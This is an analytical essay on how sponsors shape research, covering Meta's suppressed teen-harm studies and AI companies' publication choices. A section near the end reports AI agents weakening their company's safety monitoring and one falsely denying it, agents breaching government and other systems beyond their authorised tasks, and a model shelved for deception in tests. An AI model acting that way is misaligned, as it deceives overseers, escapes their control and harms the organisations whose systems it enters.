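Doctors who suspected that cigarettes were harmful could ask patients how much they smoked. Researchers who suspect that Instagram harms teenagers can question them too, but few teenagers could say how many minutes they spent on it last Tuesday or why it showed them a particular video. Meta could answer both questions from its records. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out in a 2025 paper that technology companies analyse such data every day to improve their products, so they may find a harm without looking for one. The companies' scientists generally sign nondisclosure agreements and need approval to publish.

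A decade ago, most platforms let academics request data in bulk. The companies restricted this access after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Meta has also closed CrowdTangle, a tool that many researchers used to track posts. Even the earlier data mostly covered what people shared, with little about what they saw or how the platform chose it. Researchers therefore studied users' behaviour more than the product's design. By limiting which data it provides, a company can influence what researchers study without refusing any particular study.

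Joint projects only partly solve the problem. In one, with the nonprofit Center for Open Science, Meta agreed to give four laboratories data about teenage users, but the laboratories may not ask which posts the teenagers saw. Privacy is a real reason for that limit. But Meta's own researchers had looked at such posts and found that "eating disorder adjacent" material made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. The four laboratories cannot test whether that material made anyone feel worse.

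In another joint project, on the 2020 US election, the team estimated that leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%. The p-value was 0.015, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 1.5% of the time. But the team had tested many outcomes, and correcting for this raised the p-value to 0.076, above the usual cut-off of 0.05 for statistical significance.

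The election study's stricter cut-off was statistically careful, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues object that Meta had used a cut-off of 0.1 in a study of Facebook's benefits for well-being. By that standard, the election team would have reported that leaving the platform changed votes. They add that Meta ran 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the election study, and that the team did not disclose them when it published. They compare this to fitting filters on factory chimneys only while someone measures the pollution.

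### What Meta asked its users

The fullest public account of Meta's internal studies is *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief that lawyers for six school districts filed that November. The lawyers naturally chose quotations that helped their clients. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called the quotations "cherry-picked", according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025).

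| Year | People surveyed | Result | What the public learned, according to the plaintiffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 20,000 US Facebook users | 3.1% had severe "problematic use" and 55% had mild | Only the 3.1%, as an upper bound |
| 2019 | 42,000 Facebook users in several countries | 12.5% had problematic use | Nothing |
| 2019 | 2,503 Instagram users aged 13 to 17 | One in five said Instagram made them feel worse about themselves | Nothing until a leak in 2021 |
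| 2023 | 4,000 US teenagers | 37% often used Instagram without meaning to or noticing, and 28% had trouble controlling their use | Nothing |
| 2023 | 30,000 teenagers and 30,000 adults in 12 countries | On Instagram, nearly 40% of the teenagers had the first problem and 20% had the second | Nothing |

In the 2019 study, "problematic use" meant that people very often or always felt guilty about using Facebook or unable to control their use, and that it also harmed their sleep, relationships, parenting or productivity. Readers who saw the published figure of 3.1% described as an upper bound would not have guessed that the same survey put another 55% of users in a milder category. Meta might defend the figure as counting only serious cases.

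None of these surveys can show that Instagram caused the problems. Unhappy teenagers may spend more time on their phones, and a teenager who blames Instagram for a bad mood may be mistaken. The brief also cites the one in five teenagers who felt worse about themselves but leaves out how the rest answered.

When Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked some of this research in 2021, Meta published the slides with notes that played down the conclusions. The researchers were angry, and one complained privately that the company was "making us sound incompetent". Another accepted that Meta had to dispute the claim of causation in public, but asked why it was so hard for people inside the company to take responsibility for users' bad experiences.

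### Project Mercury

Meta had already planned an experiment that could test for causation. In late 2019 its researchers designed Project Mercury with the survey firm Nielsen. They would ask a randomly chosen group of people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month, while others carried on as usual. Random assignment should make the two groups similar at the start, so a later difference in mood would probably come from stopping. The researchers would combine surveys with records from both apps and from people's phones. They considered the design much better than those of earlier outside studies.

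In the team's pilot tests, people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The brief does not give the number of participants or the size of the changes, so the effect might have been small.

Meta then stopped the project. Internally, it said that bad press about the company had influenced the participants' answers. Stone later said the method was flawed. According to Fast Company, he implied that the disappointment was over the study's failure to overcome "expectation effects". People who believe that Facebook is bad for them may feel better after quitting because they expect to, as patients may after taking a sugar pill. This is a serious problem for a study that relies on people's own reports, because participants know they have stopped using Facebook.

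It is a weaker reason for stopping the study altogether. The researchers could have asked people beforehand how they thought Facebook affected them, and checked whether those who thought it harmless improved too. The full study would also have run four times as long and included data from phones. Nick Clegg, a senior executive, asked colleagues whether media coverage could really explain the whole effect. One employee wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison.

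The result could also be too low. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that studies of short breaks can miss harm that builds up over years, and that someone who quits still lives among people who use the platform, like a non-smoker in a smoky office. Because the result could be wrong in either direction, there was good reason to run the larger experiment. In December 2020, a Meta economist gave colleagues a list of evidence that included another experiment, in which a month away from Facebook improved people's self-reported well-being.

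Another employee had asked whether, if the results were bad and leaked after Meta did not publish them, it would look like tobacco companies knowing that "cigs were bad" and keeping it to themselves. Philip Morris had stronger evidence about nicotine than Meta had from a one-week pilot. The sugar foundation's unfinished rat study is a closer comparison, because the sponsor also had a motive to stop and a practical excuse. But Meta's employees recorded their disagreement with the company's excuse, and no such record survives from the sugar foundation.

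The school districts also accuse Meta of lying to Congress. In December 2020 senators asked whether Facebook could determine if heavier use by teenage girls was correlated with signs of depression, and asked the same about anxiety. Meta answered "No" to both questions. Project Mercury does not directly contradict those answers, because the brief describes its participants only as people who used Facebook. The 2019 research on teenagers is harder to reconcile with them, because according to its report, young people openly blamed Instagram for their increased anxiety and depression. At the very least, Meta did not tell the senators in these answers that it had studied the subject.

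### Lawyers and the privilege rulings

A company lawyer can have a good reason to question a study. If a researcher calls teenagers "addicted" after measuring only how often they open an app, a lawyer who objects is making the report more accurate. The court disputes are about advice to change or block research because of how it might look in a lawsuit.

In October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia ruled that attorney-client privilege did not protect four documents from November 2022 to July 2023, which Meta had handed over in discovery and then taken back as privileged. Her *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* describes them. In two, researchers passed on lawyers' advice to remove findings about teenagers' developmental vulnerability because government investigators could use them. The third discussed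 lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health. The fourth was about a presentation to executives on the harmful content that teenagers saw.

Williams applied the crime-fraud exception and ordered Meta to produce all four. She found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed legal advice to obscure its liability in the California litigation. Probable cause is well short of proof, and she said she was not deciding whether Meta had done this. She also read the exception broadly, to cover serious misconduct in litigation as well as crime and fraud.

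Meta told Bloomberg Law that these discussions were routine and that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed" (*Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*, 2025). That may be true, but it would not cover any research that lawyers blocked before it produced findings.

Meta asked the District's appeals court for a writ of mandamus, an order that corrects a lower court before a case ends. The court refused on 16 July 2026 because it saw no "clear and indisputable error", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby that had filed a brief on Meta's side. That standard is hard to meet, so the court did not endorse Williams's reasoning by refusing.

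Federal judges in California did not go as far. Field (2026), in *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*, reports a January ruling that the crime-fraud exception did not cover certain documents about Meta's research on young users. In an order issued in May and made public in June, Magistrate Judge Peter Kang refused to apply the exception to messages about a slide deck that in-house lawyers had urged an employee to alter. Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026) notes that he did order Meta to produce other versions of the deck. The states could then compare the versions to see what had changed, even without learning what the lawyers had said.

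Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the California litigation, took a different approach in August. Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher, was due to testify that company lawyers had pushed him to change his findings. She said that a lawyer's comments on ongoing research are business advice, which privilege does not protect. She would still judge each message separately, and she ruled that one exhibit was genuine legal advice and would stay secret. She also doubted that Sattizahn's evidence was relevant, because he had studied virtual reality and the case was about social media.

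Williams's approach requires the other side to have evidence of wrongdoing before it can see a lawyer's files, while Gonzalez Rogers's only requires it to show that the lawyer was doing a manager's job. Her approach would have threatened the tobacco lawyers' practice of routing scientific reports through their own offices, even without proof of fraud.

She made these remarks during a break in a trial in Oakland, where four states accuse Meta of misleading the public about the risk of teenagers becoming addicted to Facebook and Instagram. The trial had paused because a juror was ill, according to the Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026). The wider litigation was still under way in late October, when more documents became public.

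### The documents of October 2026

The new documents included Meta's plans about Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist whose book *The Anxious Generation* links social media to a decline in young people's mental health. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* quotes a goal to "get the academic community to disavow" him. The Spanish news site Qué!'s *Meta planeó una 'estrategia de susurro' contra Jonathan Haidt* (2026) dates the discussion to 2023 and says Meta called the plan a "whisper strategy".

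Meta was entitled to dispute Haidt's claims and could have published its objections under its own name. But readers would have trusted the same objections more from professors with no apparent link to the company. John Hill had made a similar point when he advised the cigarette makers in 1953.

Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher, co-wrote both of Bak-Coleman's papers, so she already had a strong view of Meta when she wrote *It's now official, tech is the new tobacco* (2026). She reports that the documents also show that company researchers were frustrated because lawyers kept stopping them from studying young people's mental health on Meta's platforms. One researcher asked whether the lawyers would approve a study that "only included questions about social support/positive outcomes". This is a very direct form of agenda-setting, because such a study could be entirely accurate and parents would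 still learn nothing about the risks from it.

Meta also hoped to influence an assessment of social media and young people's mental health by the National Academies of Sciences, which advise the US government. It wanted to "get credit" for proposing it and to "greatly shape" its questions. If that failed, it planned to work with another group and make sure nobody evaluated the features of its products. Such an evaluation might test, for example, whether notifications at night keep teenagers awake.

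Companies often suggest questions to expert bodies, and they may know which are worth asking. Planning to keep a product's features out of a study of its effects is harder to defend. But these were hopes, and O'Connor's list includes no evidence that the Academies acted on them. In the sugar case, historians could compare the industry's report with the government plan that copied from it.

### How many researchers have ties to the industry

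Meta could easily have found academics who knew the company. In a January 2026 paper, Bak-Coleman and colleagues examined 295 prominent articles on social media and found that about half had an author with recent ties to a platform company. Of the 227 articles that explicitly declared no competing interests, 42% had such an author.

The ties were concentrated in a small group. Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had one, and the top tenth of authors accounted for 79% of the total years of funding and collaboration. Those who had published at least six of the articles almost always had a tie. Also counting editors and likely reviewers, the researchers estimate that only about one article in five had no industry ties at any stage. That estimate is less certain than the others because it assumes that anonymous reviewers resemble the 82 who agreed to let journals name them.

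The definition of a tie is broad enough that a professor who once wrote a paper with a Microsoft employee could count as tied in an article about Instagram. But when the researchers checked editors' CVs, they found that their search of public records had caught only 14% of the years in which a company had funded those editors. The researchers also disclosed their own links, including a place on a Meta grant that paid one of them nothing and Microsoft's support for a research centre where two of them work.

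The study compared the subjects of tied and independent articles, not their conclusions, so it did not test for a funding effect. Ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. This pattern could reflect distraction research, industrial selection, or simply a shared interest in misinformation.

Roughly half of the articles on mental health had ties, about the usual share. The study therefore gives no special reason to suspect researchers who doubt that social media is harming teenagers.

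### Critics who were never approached

The October documents immediately cast suspicion on Haidt's academic critics. Heer (2026), in *Meta Executives Met to ‘Get the Academic Community to Disavow’ Jonathan Haidt*, quotes several of their replies. Candice Odgers, a professor at the University of California, Irvine, objected to an article in the London *Times* that seemed to link her views to Meta's plan, and wrote that Meta had never approached her to shape her public statements. In the notes, one executive hoped to get "Gellman", apparently the statistician Andrew Gelman, to write a "take-down piece". Gelman says nobody at Meta ever contacted him about Haidt.

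These denials are credible, partly because the plan makes sense without any payment. A company that wants allies will look first for people who already agree with it. Their names in its notes show what the company thought of their views, but not how they came to hold them or whether those views are correct.

Evidence of influence would have to come from somewhere else, such as a grant, special access to data, a draft with the company's edits, or a change of opinion after a meeting. It can also help to know when a researcher first held a view. In *No one paid me to disagree with Jonathan Haidt*, danah boyd (2026) traces a disagreement with popular fears about teenagers online to graduate school, long before Meta's notes. boyd also calls Meta "unethical to the core" in the essay, which an ally of the company would be unlikely to say.

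The scientific dispute over whether social media harms teenagers is also real. In their brief, the school districts cite an expert who found that teenagers using social media for three to six hours a day had a 60% higher risk of problems such as anxiety and depression about a year later. If 10 in every 100 teenagers would otherwise have had such problems, 16 would have them at the higher risk. But the figure is an association, and something else, such as trouble at home, could lead to both heavy use and depression. Drawing on years of research and work with a crisis helpline, boyd argues that technology does not explain most of what troubles teenagers, and that some would lose a lifeline without their phones.

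Meta's plan could have misled people without corrupting any critics. Suppose twenty researchers have studied the question honestly, and ten are worried while ten are not. If Meta's staff give journalists phone numbers only for the ten who are not worried, readers will get a false impression of what scientists think. Those ten sceptics might never know about this selective sharing. Critics of Meta could create the opposite impression by treating all ten sceptics as its agents. Heer thinks the plan has already poisoned the debate, because Haidt's research may have weaknesses that are now harder to discuss.

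This kind of suspicion is not new to boyd. An early review by boyd of research on internet safety displeased Richard Blumenthal, then a state attorney general, and some of his supporters set out to prove that boyd had falsified data for the technology industry. A reporter for the television programme *Frontline* spent weeks checking the review's claims against the underlying studies, found that boyd had described the research accurately, and dropped the story.

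## AI companies' own research: what they publish and what they hold back

Lawsuits opened Meta's research files to the public. Outsiders know much less about what the developers of the leading AI models leave unpublished, and they rely mostly on journalists, former employees and the companies' own statements. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind all publish a great deal of research, but they hold some back to stay ahead of competitors, avoid legal or political trouble, or keep dangerous knowledge from spreading. These motives are hard to separate, because a company that cites public safety may also be protecting its lead.

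### Staying ahead of competitors

In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI built ChatGPT on it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing seven current and former Google DeepMind researchers, that the laboratory had since made publishing harder. Papers on generative AI that it considered strategic had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth releasing. Former researchers said the laboratory was most reluctant to release ideas that rivals could copy and results that made Gemini, Google's own model, look worse than other models.

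Delaying a new technique is ordinary commercial secrecy and doesn't mislead anyone about how well Gemini works. Holding back a comparison that Gemini lost would be closer to suppression, because customers would think better of the product than the evidence allowed. One researcher told the newspaper that DeepMind had blocked a paper with such a comparison, as well as one on weaknesses in ChatGPT, because publishing the latter might look like an attack on a rival. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocked papers about security flaws and said it still published hundreds of papers a year.

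Anthropic's motive for a more recent decision to withhold evidence is harder to classify. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could accelerate other developers.

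That reason protects Anthropic's lead, but someone worried that AI was advancing too fast could also sincerely give it. METR's readers at least know that evidence is missing and that an outsider has seen it, whereas people outside DeepMind can't allow for a paper they have never heard of. METR also remained free to criticise Anthropic, and said the company had understated the acceleration in its August risk report.

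### Avoiding legal and political trouble

AI companies study how their products affect employment, and a finding of heavy job losses could lead to new taxes or regulation. In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more hesitant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do. At least two members of its economic research team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, told colleagues in a parting message that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocate for the company.

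OpenAI replied that the team did rigorous work, including on where AI might cause disruption. In a message to staff after Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, had argued that OpenAI should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects, because it was itself putting AI into the world. That is a reasonable expectation, but it could also become an excuse to keep quiet about a problem until the company has a solution to announce.

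WIRED's report is weaker evidence than the court files on Meta's research on teenagers, in which the company's researchers complained that lawyers were blocking studies. WIRED's sources described a growing reluctance to publish, and a former employee may see an editorial disagreement as censorship.

Agenda-setting is easier to measure from outside, because anyone can count what companies publish. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss et al., 2025) examined 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from six American universities and five companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It found that the companies increasingly concentrated on testing models and on alignment, which means getting a model to behave as its developers intend. They gave less attention than before to problems that arise once people are using a model, such as bias. It also found little work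 on medical and financial uses, misinformation, and persuasive or addictive features.

Part of this has an innocent explanation, because only the developer can study a model before its release. But developers, like Meta, also hold most of the records of how people use their products, so academics may be unable to study the questions that developers neglect.

### Keeping dangerous findings secret

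On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers and private messages secure. The companies had found weaknesses and told the US government about them. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks.

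The New York Times had reported that month that the National Security Agency, which breaks codes for the US government, had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. The NSA also wanted them to limit further work to a small team coordinating with it. The joint statement did not announce a pause.

Secrecy is easier to defend here than in the other cases. Someone who learns how to break a widely used encryption method can exploit it before banks and hospitals replace it. Security researchers commonly report a flaw to the product's maker first and publish once a fix is available. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that a discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

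Even justified secrecy prevents outsiders from checking how serious the weaknesses are, and both companies benefit from a reputation for models this capable. But the government knows what the companies found, so they are not the only judges of what to withhold.

### Mathematics: successes without the failures

OpenAI had a stake in how people interpreted its mathematical proofs, because every solved problem helped advertise its models. A proof's correctness doesn't depend on who paid for it, but to judge OpenAI's models, mathematicians also needed to know how often the models failed and how much human help they had.

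In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. Some mathematicians were excited, while others feared for their field. A group that included mathematicians, computer scientists and historians proposed rules for using AI, as Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* reported the following month.

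OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten more results that summer, each solving a long-standing problem or making substantial progress on one. The company put the cost at less than $2,000 per problem. The programmer Willison (2026) pointed out on 1 August that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent that much on without finding a solution.

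Leaving out the number of problems the model tried was a mild form of selective sharing, because the cost of each success depends on it. At $2,000 per problem, the model's ten successes would have cost $4,000 each if it had tried 20 problems and $200,000 each if it had tried 1,000.

On 8 September OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the company called the model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, had been working on the problem for a year and had not yet published. OpenAI said it had started on 1 September after hearing a rumour, which it later realised was about Alpöge's work, but denied having seen that work.

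Woit (2026) suggested in *A Modest Proposal* that mathematicians borrow a rule from experimental science and explain how they obtained any proof with AI agents, including which agents and training data they used, what prompts they gave and when. This would help others use the same methods and might settle disputes over who proved a result first.

A commenter objected that nobody asks human mathematicians to make their inspiration reproducible, and that a proof checked by computer is already easier to verify than most. Woit answered that the point was to help mathematicians understand the new tools. The objection explains why OpenAI could leave out the method without weakening its proof, but it doesn't settle who deserves credit or what the model can do unaided. Another commenter complained that Alpöge, too, had published results obtained with Claude without explaining how.

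### An advisory group that could refuse

Nearly 8,000 mathematicians endorsed a protest called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, and OpenAI responded by approaching several mathematicians about an external advisory board. Those mathematicians instead set up their own body, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members include the mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Martin Hairer and the physicist Edward Witten. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts the group, which offers advice to any AI company.

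OpenAI announced the arrangement on 21 September. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the company had begun training the internal model on 28 August, and the model had already solved more than 100 long-standing problems. Mathematicians knew these solutions existed but could not read them.

Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, wrote that the group's members took no payment and had signed nothing that limited their public statements, apart from the usual confidentiality requirements. Hairer acknowledged that nine people could not represent all mathematicians, that the companies could ignore their advice, and that company publicists would try to use whatever they said to the companies' advantage. But Hairer argued that refusing to talk would have let OpenAI portray mathematicians as out of touch.

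One commenter doubted that OpenAI needed the advice, since it could easily have hired mathematicians if it had wanted to meet academic standards. But hiring them would not have given it independent critics. AGMAI's members publicly criticised OpenAI within days, while they were advising it, whereas many of the tobacco council's scientific advisers would not say what they thought about smoking.

AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), issued on 29 September, drew on more than 600 replies from mathematicians. It first asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers could not use. It said that companies that went ahead anyway should publish any significant results as soon as possible, with details of how they had obtained them, and credit earlier papers that contained the same ideas, even if the model had found those ideas independently.

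### The release of 6 October

OpenAI published 722 manuscripts a week later. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI maths release* that they fell into 372 families of related results, and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. A person had edited one paper, on the Riemann zeta function, to make it easier to read.

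OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* acknowledged AGMAI's advice and described what the company was disclosing about its methods. OpenAI had followed some of the group's requests more closely than others.

| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on unreleased models | Continued, saying the tests helped it to develop better tools for scientists |
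| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository and said it was exploring alternatives |
| Publish a summary of the model's reasoning for each result | Published ten summaries |
| Estimate the computing cost of each result | Gave estimates in terms of ChatGPT Pro use, averaging about three hours |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Published statistics on the number of problems tried |
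| Have a computer check each proof where possible | Supplied checkable versions of many proofs, but not all |

Disclosing the number of problems tried was the most useful improvement on the summer's release. If each family of results counts as one solved problem, the model solved about one problem in eleven, though this is a rough estimate because a family can contain several related results. That is still a remarkable rate for open problems, and readers could not have estimated it from the earlier announcement.

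Mathematicians, however, can learn little about how the model usually works from ten reasoning summaries for 722 manuscripts. AGMAI had also asked for the prompts and an account of how the company chose its problems, but OpenAI's announcement mentioned neither. Even full prompts would not have let anyone repeat the work, because OpenAI had not released the model, though it said it was working to do so responsibly. AGMAI warned that using private models this way "risks creating a two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field".

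OpenAI had cautioned that papers without a computer-checked proof might contain errors, and it soon had to withdraw some. On 7 October it removed three manuscripts because of a sign mistake that also undermined papers relying on the faulty argument, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026). OpenAI recorded the withdrawals in a public revision history. An openly corrected error is much less worrying than a hidden one, but outsiders would still have to find many of the remaining errors.

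The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) protested the same day. It said that mathematicians had not asked for this work and that OpenAI had ignored the advisory group's central request (AHM, 2026). It called the release "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company.

AHM was right about the central request, since OpenAI had used the group's name and advice while continuing the practice the group opposed. But AHM's charge that OpenAI had shown "total disregard" for scientific norms goes too far, because OpenAI had accepted several of the smaller requests, including one that led it to reveal how often its model failed.

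### Who interprets the results

A release on this scale can also redirect a whole field. Seskir (2026), in *Exploring Collaborative Debating Models for the future of science*, observes that a company can now choose research problems and publish a body of work that scientists then organise their own work around. The same paper describes a mathematician, Lipshitz, who used a $20-a-month Claude subscription to work on neglected questions in knot theory and spent 50 to 100 hours checking and rewriting the proofs. If each of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts needed as much work, one person would take about 36,000 to 72,000 hours, or 19 to 38 years full-time, to get through them.

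Mathematicians who spent time on OpenAI's results had less for their own questions. This would be agenda-setting even if every manuscript were correct and important. The tobacco council influenced biology by choosing which proposals to fund, whereas OpenAI could influence mathematics simply by supplying answers faster than anyone could absorb them.

AGMAI had asked companies to pay for work to understand their results but let existing nonprofit institutions decide how to spend the money. On 15 October the Simons Foundation, which funds research in mathematics, announced a $15 million programme with OpenAI and Anthropic, to which OpenAI pledged $5 million. The foundation would choose which proposals to fund, which gave some protection against the companies' preferences, although researchers would also receive AI tools and computing from the companies.

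AGMAI also warned that month, in Seskir's summary, that if companies named the researchers who would interpret AI results, mathematicians would lose some control over their own field and have a reason to align themselves with the companies' priorities. This could happen without bribery, because someone who reads a major result weeks before everyone else can give the first lectures and write the first papers on it, and colleagues may conclude that staying on good terms with the company is to their advantage.

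On 26 October OpenAI adopted a version of the practice. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced three results, in mathematics, computer science and physics, and called the manuscripts "a form of raw research data". The company had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and organise groups to understand the manuscripts. Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* that one result disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how quickly certain logic problems become harder as they grow. Computer scientists had used it to argue that many other problems have no fast solution.

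The groups had more independence than the word "shepherds" might suggest. OpenAI let them reach their own conclusions and help decide how to release the results. It also acknowledged that its choice of organisers affected who took part first and who had early access, which a tobacco lawyer picking scientists for a special project would not have disclosed voluntarily.

The admission did not satisfy AGMAI, which wanted everyone to have the same access. On 27 October theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, quoted the group's request for immediate release. OpenAI had said it was waiting for a computer-checkable version of the proof, then said that version was complete. AGMAI therefore argued that there was "no scientific reason for delaying the release any further". The group praised the scientists OpenAI had chosen and objected only to their head start.

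The delays in this case were short. The manuscripts came out about two weeks after the announcement of more than 100 solutions, and a late proof could not injure anyone the way late evidence about nicotine could. But mathematicians were unusually well placed to resist, because they could check the results themselves and thousands of them objected together. A few economists inside a company would find it much harder to make it publish a finding about jobs.

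### Findings that hurt the company

OpenAI and Anthropic also published evidence in 2026 of their own products misbehaving. Fortune reported that by 16 October OpenAI had disclosed 19 such cases involving its agents, most of them from May or June. On 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that the agents might simply have been too persistent, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

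Some of these disclosures came late. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September. That delay was short compared with those of the tobacco companies, but long for the owner of a breached system. At the end of September OpenAI apologised and named four agencies whose systems its models had accessed (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*).

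Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, the company also faulted the models, judging that they had behaved recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. British government testers reported a separate incident involving Anthropic's models.

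Neither company was entirely free to stay silent, because the owners of the systems might have discovered the intrusions themselves. A company may also benefit from disclosure, since a frank report can reassure customers and head off stricter rules. OpenAI reported 19 cases but not how many agent tasks it examined, so readers cannot tell how common misbehaviour is or how worried to be. Willison found the same gap in the mathematics results.

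OpenAI gave up more when it shelved a finished product. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but the Wall Street Journal reported in late September that the model had been more deceptive in tests and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release Astra because the model had failed to meet safety standards, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short in alignment tests. OpenAI acted on its test results, whereas Philip Morris closed its nicotine laboratory when the results became inconvenient.

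The disclosure did OpenAI limited harm, because the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks later. A company can treat deception in a model as a fault to fix before the next version. It could not so easily fix the problem if its research found that AI permanently lowers wages, and WIRED's sources said OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on economic harm. A company's candour about deceptive models is therefore weak evidence that it will be candid about economic harm.

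Outside evaluators could make disclosure depend less on the company's choice. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would examine the company's models and safeguards from inside. The arrangements cover conflicts of interest, disputes and the timing of publication. An evaluator's independence can depend on who controls publication, as Ethyl's veto over the Bureau of Mines' study of leaded petrol showed. METR was able to publish its conclusions about Anthropic, including criticism, but Anthropic decided how much of the evidence readers could see.

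## What the cases share, and how large the effect of sponsorship is

In each case in this table, the sponsor had some control over which questions people studied, which results they published or who heard about them. None of the cases depended on invented data.

| | Who held the data | Who chose the questions | What the sponsor hid or suppressed | Who exposed it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
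| Tobacco | Independent doctors on lung cancer; the companies on nicotine and sidestream smoke | Universities, governments and the industry | Experiments on nicotine and sidestream smoke | A paralegal, a former company scientist and lawyers suing the companies | 12 years for nicotine, 22 for sidestream smoke |
| Leaded petrol | Almost entirely Kehoe's laboratory | Kehoe and the makers | No known study, since few other people were looking | Clair Patterson, a geochemist | 39 years |
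| Sugar | University scientists; the sugar foundation had the interim rat results | The foundation, and officials who copied part of its report | Its payment for the Harvard review, and possibly the rat study | Cristin Kearns, using a university archive | 49 years for the payment, 47 for the rat study |
| Meta | Meta | Meta's managers and lawyers | Surveys of teenagers and Project Mercury | Frances Haugen and lawyers for school districts | 2 years for one survey, 5 or 6 for Project Mercury |
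| AI companies | The developers | The developers | Reportedly, a comparison that Gemini lost and some research on economic harm | Current and former employees, through journalists | Unknown |

The delay for leaded petrol runs from 1926, when a government committee asked Congress to pay for public research, to Patterson's paper of 1965. The other delays run from a payment or result to its disclosure. They probably understate how long sponsors can keep secrets, because the table can include only secrets that came out. Most came out through leaks, lawsuits and archives. The exception was Patterson, who exposed the weakness in Kehoe's research by measuring lead more carefully.

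### Why Kehoe had so few opponents

Any doctor could study smoking by questioning patients, but lead was much harder to investigate. People could not say how much they had absorbed, a child who learned a little more slowly did not look ill, and few scientists had a laboratory as clean as Patterson's.

The tobacco companies therefore had to weaken evidence that others had already published, while Ethyl mainly needed to keep one respected laboratory running.

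Kehoe's near-monopoly on evidence about lead delayed the science, whereas the tobacco companies mostly delayed the public's response to it. But a monopoly on evidence is fragile, because one outsider with better measurements could contradict Kehoe's claim that the lead in people's bodies was natural. The tobacco campaign survived decades of contrary studies because it never depended on the industry having the only data.

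Sugar falls somewhere between the two. Any university could run a study that fed volunteers sugar, so the sugar foundation could shape a review or a government plan but could not stop other scientists from studying the subject.

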